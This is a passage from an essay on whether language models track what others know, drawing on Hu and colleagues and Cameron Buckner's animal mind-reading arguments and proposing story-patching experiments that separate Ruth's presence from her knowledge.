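Finding a variable in a model doesn't establish what the variable represents. Hu and colleagues note that people who say a model has theory of mind may mean either that it gives the same answers as people or that it gets them by the same computation. A program that multiplies and one that looks up each product in a table, for example, give the same answers by different computations. Hu and colleagues also imagine an engineer who hears that animals recognise themselves in mirrors if they touch a red dot on their forehead, and who builds a robot with the rule "if there is a red dot in view, raise an arm to the forehead". The robot passes the test, but that doesn't show that it recognises itself.

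In their view, this explains much of the disagreement about language models, because favourable studies mostly compare answers and critical ones mostly try to reveal the computation behind them. But matching the human computation is a stricter requirement than tracking knowledge. Psychologists still disagree about how people work out what others know, whether by theory, by simulation or by going directly from visible features to mental states. A model could use a method unlike any of these and still have an internal state that tracks what Ruth knows.

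The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, asks when such a state would be about knowing or seeing and not just about the cues for it. He points out that this difficulty isn't specific to concepts of minds. People recognise cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure, so a horse in a good cow costume, with a hidden loudspeaker and some manure, would fool anyone. People's concept of a cow therefore correlates better with those cues than with cows, yet nobody concludes that the concept is only about looks, moos and smells. A sceptic who says that an animal's idea of seeing is only an idea of lines of gaze needs to explain why cows are different.

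Buckner argues that better experiments alone won't settle this. His example is an experiment that Robert Lurz designed to escape the logical problem. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that a dominant one takes yellow bananas and ignores orange fakes. It learns separately, with other objects, that a red transparent barrier makes yellow things look orange. Then it sees a yellow banana behind the red barrier. If it thinks about how things look to others, it should expect the dominant to ignore the banana, whereas a simple line-of-gaze rule predicts that the dominant will take it. But Buckner shows that a more complicated rule makes the same prediction as mindreading. The chimpanzee could group yellow things behind red barriers with orange things in the open, because both seem to offer it the same opportunities for action, and expect the dominant to treat them alike.

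His own suggestion, adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske, is to look at how a representation changes with learning. If an animal keeps adding new cues to the representation, and those cues have in common that they indicate seeing, then the representation is about seeing. The animal should also combine each new cue with the old ones in unfamiliar situations. It doesn't have to learn every possible cue or get every case right.

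Researchers testing a language model can begin by separating knowledge from presence. They could start with a story in which Ruth is away, hears nothing and will look for the keys in the drawer. They would then find the part of the model's state that seems to carry her knowledge and replace it with the same part from each of four other stories, in all of which the keys are moved to the coat.

| Story that supplies the replacement | Answer if the part carries presence | Answer if the part carries knowledge |
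|---|---|---|
| Ruth is in the room and watches | coat | coat |
| Ruth is in the room but asleep | coat | drawer |
| Ruth is away and her colleague phones her | drawer | coat |
| Ruth is away and her colleague phones a wrong number | drawer | drawer |

The stories in which Ruth watches and those in which the call doesn't reach her can't show whether a probe detects her presence or her knowledge. Ordinary false-belief tests consist almost entirely of such stories, so a probe trained only on them could detect presence while its designers believed it was detecting knowledge.

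Buckner's learning criterion suggests a further step. Suppose Ruth's desk has two lamps that the story never explains. In the prompt's examples, she goes straight to the right place whenever the green lamp was on, whether or not she was in the office when things moved. The blue lamp was on whenever she was in the office, and has no other connection with where she goes. The tester then asks about new scenes with only one lamp on, and about actions not in the examples, such as whether to tell Ruth about the move or send someone to ask her. If the model relies on the green lamp in these cases too, and the part of its state that responded to watching and phone calls now responds to the green lamp but not the blue one, similar wording can't easily explain the result.

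A sceptic could say that the state represents "information has reached Ruth" rather than "Ruth knows". The difference matters if the two descriptions lead to different predictions, for instance when Ruth forgets what she read, disbelieves it or fails to realise that the "Conference Suite" in the notice is Room 9. If the state matches what Ruth knows in those cases too, the sceptic has little reason to prefer the first description.
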